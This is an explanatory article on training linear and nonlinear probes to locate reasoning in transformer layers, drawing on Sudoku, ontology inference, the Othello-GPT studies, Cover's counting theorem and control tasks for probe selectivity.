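# Using probes to locate puzzle solving and ontological inference in the middle layers of transformer language models

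## Puzzles, ontologies and the layers of a transformer

Most current language models, including the ones in ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises a set of vectors, and the model uses the final vectors to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers, who study what these networks compute internally, have long tried to find out whether particular kinds of computation happen at particular depths. A common view is that reasoning happens in the middle layers. Puzzles and ontology tasks make this view easier to test than most other tasks do. In a puzzle, every step either obeys the rules or breaks them. An ontology is a set of classes and members linked by relations such as "is a" and "part of".

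The main tool is the probe, a small predictor that researchers train on a frozen model's internal vectors to recover a chosen property, such as whether a digit already appears in a Sudoku row. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this limitation the "causal gap".

Where reasoning happens in a model matters more now that models solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

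### From tokens to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the four parts of the standard design. A token embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A position encoding adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The stack of layers transforms these vectors, and an output layer converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

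A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token prompt, and anyone who trains a probe must choose which to read.

Each layer has two components. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, divides by the square root of the number of coordinates in the query, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The update is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and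 earlier tokens, so the hidden state of a digit near the top of a Sudoku grid cannot contain information about the rows below. A probe for a property of the whole grid therefore has to read a token that comes after the grid.

The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. To compute W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, it expands the hidden state h into a larger vector, applies a nonlinear function σ (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and shrinks the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP blocks as often transforming that information or retrieving stored facts.

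Neither component replaces the hidden state. Each one adds its output to what is already there. If hₗ stands for the hidden states of all tokens after layer l, then

aₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = aₗ + MLPₗ(aₗ)

Barez and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because neighbouring components can absorb most of it. Applying the two equations repeatedly shows that a hidden state equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention modules and MLP blocks. This running sum is the residual stream, which each component "reads from" and "writes to", in the phrasing of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Whatever layer 8 writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may well find something the model worked out much earlier.

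The stack also limits reasoning, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the number of sequential computations a transformer can do in a single pass cannot exceed its depth. A chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, gets around this limit because the model feeds each written token back into the first layer and runs another pass. Without a chain of thought, every intermediate result has to appear somewhere between the first layer and the last, early enough for later layers to build on it, so it makes sense to ask at which layer a given step happens.

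### Constraints and class links

Puzzle solving means finding an answer that satisfies a set of explicit constraints. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box must hold every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If an empty cell's row already has 1, 4, 6 and 9, its column has 2, 6 and 7, and its box has 3, 4 and 8, the cell must be 5. The row alone leaves five candidates, and neither the column nor the box is enough by itself, so a solver has to collect digits from all three and combine them.

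These puzzles suit probing because their intermediate facts are definite. A row either contains a 4 or it doesn't, and a short program can label thousands of grids correctly. By contrast, a riddle solved by sudden insight has no agreed list of states that a solver passes through on the way to the solution.

Ontological inference draws conclusions from "is a" links. It relies on transitivity, the rule that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C, and on property inheritance, the rule that a member has a property if its class has it. Suppose a prompt states that every zorp is a flim, that every flim is a grent, that all grents have striped tails, and that Milo is a zorp. Then Milo is a grent by transitivity and has a striped tail by inheritance, although no sentence in the prompt mentions Milo and tails together.

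The invented words in that example matter because sparrows and birds appear in countless training documents, so a model may complete "sparrows have" with "feathers" by retrieving a stored association, without any inference. Its only information about zorps comes from the prompt. A hierarchy learned in training is stored in the model's weights, and a probe for it tests how the model organises that knowledge. A hierarchy given only in the prompt has to be assembled in the model's hidden states as it processes the text. Success with sparrows is therefore weak evidence that a model can make the same inferences about zorps.

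*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between recall (retrieving memorised facts) and reasoning (inference over several steps), and starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether the two rely on separate circuits inside the model. Confusing them can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model reasons. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes experiments on questions that need an intermediate entity, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, which requires identifying France. When models reasoned properly, the intermediate entity showed up in their hidden states. When a question allowed a direct association between the first entity and the answer, the models skipped the intermediate entity. Removing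 those shortcuts reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

The depth limit also applies to class links. Deciding whether Milo is a grent amounts to checking whether a path connects two points in a graph, and according to Pan and colleagues, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this problem at every size. A three-link chain is easy, but as chains grow longer, a model that writes out no intermediate steps will eventually run out of layers unless it has found a shortcut.

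### A thesis proposal that pairs the two domains

Mihir Panchal, of the Dwarkadas J. Sanghvi College of Engineering in Mumbai, set out a plan to study both domains together at a student research workshop in December 2025. Panchal (2025), in *Thesis Proposal*, treats them as complementary. Puzzles represent reasoning by procedure, with a solution path that a researcher can check step by step. Ontologies represent reasoning over declared knowledge, where the hierarchy itself fixes which inferences are valid. The proposal has four research questions:

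1. Localisation: do the computations behind reasoning cluster in particular layers, and do constraint satisfaction and hierarchical reasoning favour different ones?
2. Mechanism: which circuits carry out multi-step reasoning in each domain, and do the two domains share them?
3. Failure modes: do models make systematic errors that a probe at a particular layer could detect before they reach the output?
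4. Intervention: can changes to the middle layers, guided by probes, make reasoning more reliable without harming general language ability, and what do stronger changes cost in creative problem solving?

It matters whether reasoning is concentrated in particular layers. If it were spread evenly across all of them, there would be no obvious layer at which to watch for errors or correct them.

Panchal defines the middle layers as layers L/3 to 2L/3, where L is the total number of layers. In a 32-layer model, these are roughly layers 11 to 21. Models of different sizes can be compared by depth fraction, a layer's number divided by L, which is about 0.33 to 0.67 for the middle layers. The proposal is to track the size of the hidden states in these layers, the change in their direction from one layer to the next, and the mutual information between pairs of layers (how much information one layer's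 states carry about another's). None of these measurements is specific to reasoning, since hidden states also change size and direction when a model processes a recipe. They would need to be compared with the same measurements on text that requires no inference.

Panchal plans MLP probes with two or three hidden layers, trained on frozen hidden states. For puzzles, one probe would classify whether a hidden state encodes a valid puzzle state, and another would predict the next valid operation from a fixed set. For ontologies, the probe targets include parent and child classes, siblings under the same parent, and cases where something inherits from several classes. Panchal also plans attention-based probes that relate one reasoning step to another, and a test of whether probes trained in one domain transfer to the other. Probes this large can do some computation of their own, so their successes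 are harder to interpret than those of a linear probe.

The proposal describes planned work and reports no probe accuracies, layer-by-layer scores or other results. Its worked example, in which a system catches and repairs a faulty syllogism about runners, teachers and attendees, illustrates how the finished tool should behave. The four-year timetable has a pilot set of 500 annotated examples in the first year, the full analysis of the middle layers in the second, and validated interventions only in the fourth.

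### Do the middle layers mediate reasoning?

Panchal makes one empirical claim that a reader can check now, that layers L/3 to 2L/3 are "empirically shown to mediate multi-step reasoning". The proposal cites two 2024 papers for this, under the names Li and Sharma, but neither supports wording that strong. In the introduction, Panchal writes more cautiously that empirical studies "suggest" a crucial role for the middle layers.

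The only 2024 paper by a Li in the bibliography is about chain of thought, and its main results are theorems about what transformers can compute in principle. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly those that shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T written steps, and hidden states that grow slowly with the length of the input, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, and found that written steps helped dramatically on tasks that are hard to compute in parallel, above all in models with few layers. These results depend on how many layers a model has, and the theorems give no special role to the middle third. Panchal's literature review correctly cites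 the paper as a theoretical account of why chain of thought works.

The other citation is more relevant, but it concerns a different task and mostly a different kind of network. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied Mamba, a recurrent model that uses convolutions and gates instead of a transformer's attention and MLP blocks. They ran it on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", ran it again with Pelé as the subject, and copied single hidden states from the first run into the second to see how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Averaged over 400 facts, the copied states had strong effects in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in late layers at the last token of the prompt. They repeated the experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, and concluded that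 the two architectures have much in common in how they recall facts.

The finding about middle layers is real and extends in part to a transformer. But recalling which sport Michael Jordan played takes one stored fact, and no step depends on the result of an earlier one, so the experiment counts as recall under the distinction that Fartale and colleagues draw.

There is better evidence for the claim than the paper cited. Pan and colleagues describe a different 2024 paper, also with a first author named Li, which found that the results of unwritten reasoning emerge in intermediate layers and influence the final answer. Panchal may have had that paper in mind. Other studies in the same survey divide the work between layers differently. In one, early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to finish the inference. In another, lower layers select the relevant statements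 and higher layers carry out the reasoning steps. The studies agree that models work in stages spread over their depth, but not on a boundary at one third or two thirds.

The most direct support comes from *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which combined localisation, analysis of representations and interventions. It found stronger evidence in the middle layers than in the outer ones that information about individual tokens is converted into compact rules that hold whatever the vocabulary. The outer layers did more to preserve information and pass it along. The zorp example requires something similar, since the rule must still apply when the words change. However, the result concerns abstract rules in general and does not establish whether representations of a Sudoku row or an inherited property form at the same depth. Panchal chose the cut-offs L/3 and 2L/3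 in advance, and testing them for those cases requires training probes on the outer layers as well.

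## How linear and nonlinear probes read a hidden state

To compare the middle layers with the outer ones, researchers train the same kind of probe at every layer and see where it succeeds. They first choose a target for the probe to predict. For a Sudoku grid, the target could be whether the top row contains a 4, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two labels should be about equally common. If 95% of the grids have a 4 in the top row, a probe can be right 95% of the time by always answering "yes", without learning anything.

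The next choice is the token position. For a property of the whole grid, the position cannot come before the grid's last token. Researchers must also choose how to handle words that span several tokens. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for the identity and grammatical form of words, using the hidden state of each word's last token. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) probed two models for the latitude and longitude of cities, averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt. An average can include information from every position, but the probe then can't show which token the information came from.

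The researcher then runs the model once on each example and stores the hidden state at the chosen position after every layer. With 400 grids and a 32-layer model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, this produces 32 tables, each with 400 rows and 4,096 columns.

The examples also need to be split into training and test sets. Li and Subramani used 70% to train their probes, 10% to choose settings and 20% for the final test. When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. Chen and colleagues divided theirs into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. Examples from the same puzzle all belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the puzzle.

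Finally, the researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's table and scores it on the held-out examples. The depth profile is a plot of these scores by layer.

### What each kind of probe can express

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. For a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, b is an offset, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe predicts label 1 wherever w·h + b is positive, so its boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space of hidden states in two. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights.

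Logistic regression can combine weak evidence from thousands of coordinates, but it cannot make the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another. It also cannot answer "yes" only for a middle range of values along its weight vector w, because moving in the direction of w always makes "yes" more likely.

The difference-of-means probe is simpler still. It averages the hidden states of each class and takes

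w = μ₁ − μ₀

as its direction, with a threshold halfway between the two averages. It can express nothing that logistic regression cannot. It also ignores correlations between coordinates: if one coordinate swings widely for unrelated reasons, that noise goes straight into the score, whereas logistic regression can cancel it with another coordinate that carries the same noise. Its advantage is that it needs only two averages and no optimisation.

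The usual nonlinear probe is a two-layer MLP:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

W₂ maps the hidden state to a set of hidden units, ReLU sets negative values to zero, W₁ turns the units into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function, so it can find properties that no weighted sum can.

All of these probes can predict numbers instead of classes, but the training loss must suit the target. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line on the globe. They trained a second set of probes using distance along the Earth's surface as the loss, and the cities of different countries separated much more clearly on the predicted map.

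A class hierarchy calls for a probe that compares pairs of hidden states. Hewitt and Manning introduced the distance probe in 2019 to look for grammatical trees in the hidden states of words. As *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) sets it out, a matrix B maps each hidden state into a new space, and training adjusts B until

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between i and j in the tree

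A companion probe fits ‖Bhᵢ‖² to the depth of item i in the tree.

The distance is squared so that it can equal the number of links between two items in a tree. For example, suppose Milo is a zorp, every zorp is a flim and every flim is a grent. "Grent" can be placed at the origin, followed by "flim", "zorp" and "Milo", each one unit from the last and at a right angle to all earlier steps. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from "Milo" to "grent" is 3, the number of links between them, while the plain distance is √3. The same construction works for any tree.

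The distance probe cannot express direction. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so "every zorp is a flim" and "every flim is a zorp" give the same distance. Milo is two links from flim, a class that contains him, and also two links from any other zorp, his sibling, so distance alone cannot distinguish the two relations, though the depth probe can. The distance probe also cannot express the type of link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) raised this limitation for grammar, where relations have both a type and a direction. The polar probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as an extension of the distance probe, predicts both. An ontology with "is a" and "part of" links needs a similar probe.

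### When an MLP probe beats a linear one

Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap as a nonlinear probe's accuracy minus a linear probe's accuracy at the same layer. When both probes are accurate and the gap is near zero, a weighted sum of the hidden state's values recovers about as much as the nonlinear probe does. They found this for grammatical form in English, where both kinds of probe scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer.

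When an MLP probe outperforms a linear probe, the result is harder to interpret. The layer may hold the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Or it may hold only the information needed to compute the property, and the MLP probe does the computation. For example, if a hidden state lists the digits in a Sudoku row, a large enough MLP can learn to check for repeats, whether or not the model does.

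Gaps can also be negative, meaning the linear probe is more accurate than the MLP, and these usually reflect the probe more than the model. For word identity, Li and Subramani describe higher accuracies for MLPs in one passage but gaps of −0.2 to −0.5 in another, so their evidence does not settle how models store it. Their MLP also had to distinguish thousands of words through only 64 hidden units, a bottleneck the linear probe did not have, which alone could produce a negative gap.

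Linear probe scores can be misleading when compared across layers, as a puzzle from July 2026 shows. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small network that passes sentence embeddings from a frozen language model through a five-layer MLP to predict eight yes-or-no features. Logistic regression for one of them, "country", scores 0.99 after the first layer, 0.43 after the second and 0.96 after the third. Every other feature scores above 0.97 at the second layer. The linear scores alone suggest that the network computes the country feature, discards it and computes it again.

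The third layer receives only the output of the second, so any information a probe finds at layer 3 must already have been present at layer 2. Indeed, an MLP probe at layer 2 scores 0.96.

The second layer stores "country" as an exclusive-or (XOR) with another feature, "food". In simplified form, write c = +1 if the country feature is present and −1 if it is not, and define f in the same way for food. The layer holds f and the product u = c × f, but not c itself. To get c back, a probe has to multiply u by f. In terms of u and f, a linear probe for country would have to satisfy four conditions:

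w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 (country and food both present)

−w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 (country present, food absent)

−w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (country absent, food present)

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 (both absent)

Adding the first two inequalities gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. If the cases are equally common, both classes average to the origin. The difference of means is therefore zero, and the best-fitting logistic regression has zero weights, which amounts to guessing. An MLP needs only two hidden units, because ReLU(u + f) + ReLU(−u − f) equals 2 when u and f have the same sign and 0 otherwise, which is the country feature.

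In the puzzle network, multiplying the relevant coordinate by the sign of the food feature raises the linear score from 0.43 to 0.93. Replacing that one coordinate with its value from another example also flips the network's later outputs, so the network uses this coordinate.

Transformers complicate the argument slightly, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. A probe score that rises at one position may therefore reflect new information arriving there. If a linear probe's score falls and then recovers at the same position, researchers should try an MLP probe before concluding that the model lost the information.

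### The Othello board

In research on Othello, a gap between linear and nonlinear probes turned out to depend on how researchers had labelled the board, although it at first appeared to show how a model stores its knowledge. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. The list of moves determines the state of the board, but a disc may change colour several times after a player places it.

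Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", and the model was not given the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the team trained a second model without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That model made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

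Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Two-layer MLP probes had an error of 11.3% after the first layer, which fell to 1.7% after the seventh and rose to 4.6% after the eighth. On the randomised network, their error was about 26%. They concluded that the model represents the board, but that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

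The nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* also raises. The randomised network partly answers this, since the same probes could not reconstruct the board from an arbitrary scrambling of the moves. But training could have organised the information needed to work out the board without combining it, and a probe could then have combined it.

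The team therefore tested whether the model uses this information. They chose a square, say a white one, and used the probe's gradient to nudge the hidden state until the probe classified the square as black:

h′ = h − α ∂Loss(probe(h), edited board)/∂h

Editing a single layer would not have been enough, because later layers also receive information about the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, at the last move of the game. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

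A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games. Linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%, and MLP probes for the same labels peaked at 98.7%.

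The explanation is another exclusive-or, because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. The model represents relative colour as a direction. An MLP probe can combine that with whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot, because it only computes a weighted sum. If Black were to move in every position in the data, the "mine/yours" and "black/white" labels would be equivalent, and a linear probe would succeed with either.

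The 75% figure also fits this account. Li and colleagues note that always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. A probe that spotted every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76% of the time, so the linear probes for black and white did little more than find the empty squares.

A linear probe can fail because the researcher trained it to predict the wrong variable, so its failure does not show that the layer lacks the information or stores it nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural categories for someone looking at the board, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting the moves of alternating players. The same problem could arise with puzzles. A model could track which digits a Sudoku row still lacks, relative to the cell it is about to fill,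 and a probe trained on a different description of the row could miss this.

The new labels also simplified the intervention. To turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at each layer, with no gradient steps. The average number of errors was then 0.10, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an intervention.

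A linear probe's score can also be split into separate contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP block, because the residual stream is the sum of their outputs. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the model identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer broadcast which squares players have already used. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads act and 98.9% immediately afterwards.

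Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than a fully correct board representation does. This suggests that the model also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, in addition to this representation. Editing the representation still changed the model's moves in those positions.

### Later work on Othello

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of the eight-layer Othello model and found that one with four layers and one attention head responded to interventions in much the same way. Even a model with one layer and one head made legal moves about 95% of the time, so legal play alone is weak evidence that a model represents the whole board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to seven model families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, because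 earlier work had mostly used small GPT-2-style models.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. A linear probe at layer 5 was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. After the probe's two directions for each square were removed, a retrained probe was only 33% accurate, which the paper treats as chance for three classes. The paper concludes that the representation is unique. The experiment supports this for linear representations, but a linear probe could miss a surviving copy that is encoded nonlinearly, as the country feature is in the BlueDot puzzle.

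The most useful re-analysis for judging the original probes is by Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg asked how well one could predict the board from knowing only who placed each disc, with no flips at all. The answer is 80% for black and white, so the linear black/white probe, at 74%, does worse than a method that ignores the central rule of the game. For "mine" and "theirs" the same shortcut gets 81%, and the linear probe gets 99%. Garg expresses this as the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves:

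U = (probe score − baseline)/(ceiling − baseline)

A score of 100% is possible in principle, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe achieves 92% of the possible improvement with relative labels and −30% with black and white labels. Garg's nonlinear probe achieves 45% with black and white labels. Only the result with relative labels is strong evidence that a linear readout captures the effect of the flips.

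Most work in 2026 assumes that a linear probe can read the board state, and builds on that. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using 64 separate probes misses an obvious regularity, since the square and the colour of its disc are distinct concepts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) detects rule violations from hidden states after layer 5, using linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable directions without labels.

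Othello-GPT only partly supports the claim about middle layers. Layer 5 of 8, at a depth fraction of 0.63, is in the middle third, but Li and colleagues' MLP probes were most accurate after layer 7, at a depth fraction of 0.88. Neither figure applies directly to a general language model, because Othello-GPT has just eight layers and only plays Othello.

### Why small samples mislead

Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to train on, though their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. Puzzle and ontology datasets are often far smaller, and Panchal's pilot set has only 500 examples. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even when the hidden states contain nothing relevant.

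Suppose a linear probe is trained on 400 grids, each with a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates. Finding a w and b that give exactly +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one means solving 400 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and the offset). If the left-hand sides of the equations are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss.

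Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, analysed the general case. Suppose N points lie in m dimensions in general position, which means that any m or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(N, m) be the number of ways to label them with two classes so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for C(N, m − 1) labellings. Therefore

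C(N + 1, m) = C(N, m) + C(N, m − 1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1, m) = 2, and repeated use of the rule gives

C(N, m) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose m−1)]

A probe with an offset does not have to pass through the origin. The offset acts as one extra dimension, so m = d + 1 for hidden states with d coordinates. If N is at most d + 1, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient for N − 1. These add up to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so C = 2ᴺ, and the probe can separate the points under every possible labelling.

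Four points in a plane have 2⁴ = 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 that a straight line can separate. When the points are the corners of a square, the other two are the exclusive-or and its reverse.

More examples help only gradually. A hyperplane can separate half of all random labellings when the number of examples is twice the number of weights, which is 8,194 examples for 4,096 coordinates. Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training set put it in different classes. With 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For random labellings, the share of ambiguous points does not fall to one in ten until there are about 11 examples per dimension, or some 45,000 examples. Real probes can do much better, because examples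 with the same label tend to cluster and training methods are more likely to find some hyperplanes than others. Cover deliberately left out both effects. Probes generalise because of these effects, and a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence of them.

Linear probes often fit their training data perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found a linear classifier with zero training error in 152 of 168 cases. It found one at every layer for the sarcasm dataset, so a plot of training accuracy by layer would be flat at 100%.

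Simpler probes have the same weakness. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent Gaussian noise and the 400 labels were assigned by coin toss, a difference-of-means probe would classify about 99.9% of its training examples correctly, but would be right only half the time on new ones. The training accuracy would be high because each example pulls the average of its class towards itself.

So only held-out accuracy counts, but it is also noisy. Holding out a fifth of 400 examples leaves 80 for testing. With balanced labels, a probe that guesses at random on those 80 will score between about 39% and 61% in 19 runs out of 20. A depth profile repeats the test at 32 layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely at one of them.

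A probe trained on too few examples can also miss information that the hidden state contains. *Before the Choice* (2026) probed hidden states with 5,376 coordinates and included a control target to check the method's sensitivity. The control score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. A researcher who stopped at 218 examples could have concluded that the model barely encoded the control target.

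Making a probe smaller does not necessarily stop it from fitting arbitrary labels. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) trained an MLP probe with ten hidden units to separate "must halt" steps from "safe" ones, using 357 steps that included 48 distinct "must halt" questions. The paper argues that a linear classifier in ten dimensions can fit arbitrary labels for at most 11 points, far fewer than 48. But this limit applies only if the points' positions in the ten dimensions are fixed, and here training also chooses the positions. The probe's 53,781 parameters imply an input of 5,376 coordinates, and in that many dimensions even a single hidden unit could separate 357 points in general position under any labelling. The paper's other test is more informative. The researchers left out one "must halt" question at a time and retrained the probe, which then classified the missing question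 correctly in 29 of 48 cases (60%), compared with the paper's estimate of 37% for a probe with no information about the question.

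## Controls that separate reasoning from surface cues

A good score on new examples shows that a probe has found a real pattern in the hidden states, but the pattern may have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The probe may have learned to solve the task itself, using hidden states that contain only the information needed to solve it. Or it may rely on a cue that varies with the label, such as the length of the prompt. These two problems need different controls, and a probe that passes every test for one can still fail the tests for the other.

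### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much a probe can learn on its own, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task that it could solve only by memorising. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag from the same set and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might be a verb throughout. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

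selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it does nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so its lead is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP helped to restrain it. The most popular method at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it mostly did not help.

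Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both the real task and the control task.

A high control score can come partly from information in the hidden states, not just from what the probe itself learns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes models through prompts instead of separate classifiers, reports 74.5% on a control task that gives each word a random tag, only 19.8 points below the real task. Prompting had the worst selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of the methods compared, although it ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. The control task assumes that hidden states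 contain no information about the random tags, but the tags depend on word identity, which hidden states do contain.

Puzzles need a modified control in which the random labels are attached to something that recurs, such as an invented class name or the position of a reasoning step. Random tags for words carry over from training to test because the same words recur. But if every Sudoku grid is new and gets its own random label, no probe can beat 50% on held-out grids, and selectivity is just task accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

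*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run lets the model succeed. Copying succeeds more often from early positions, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Scores are in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B's.

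### Is a powerful probe a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. If the goal is to find out how much information a hidden state R holds about a label T, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected loss on new examples, written H_q(T | R), can never be lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

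I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a hidden state encoding the answer. They also object that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves a lot of it.

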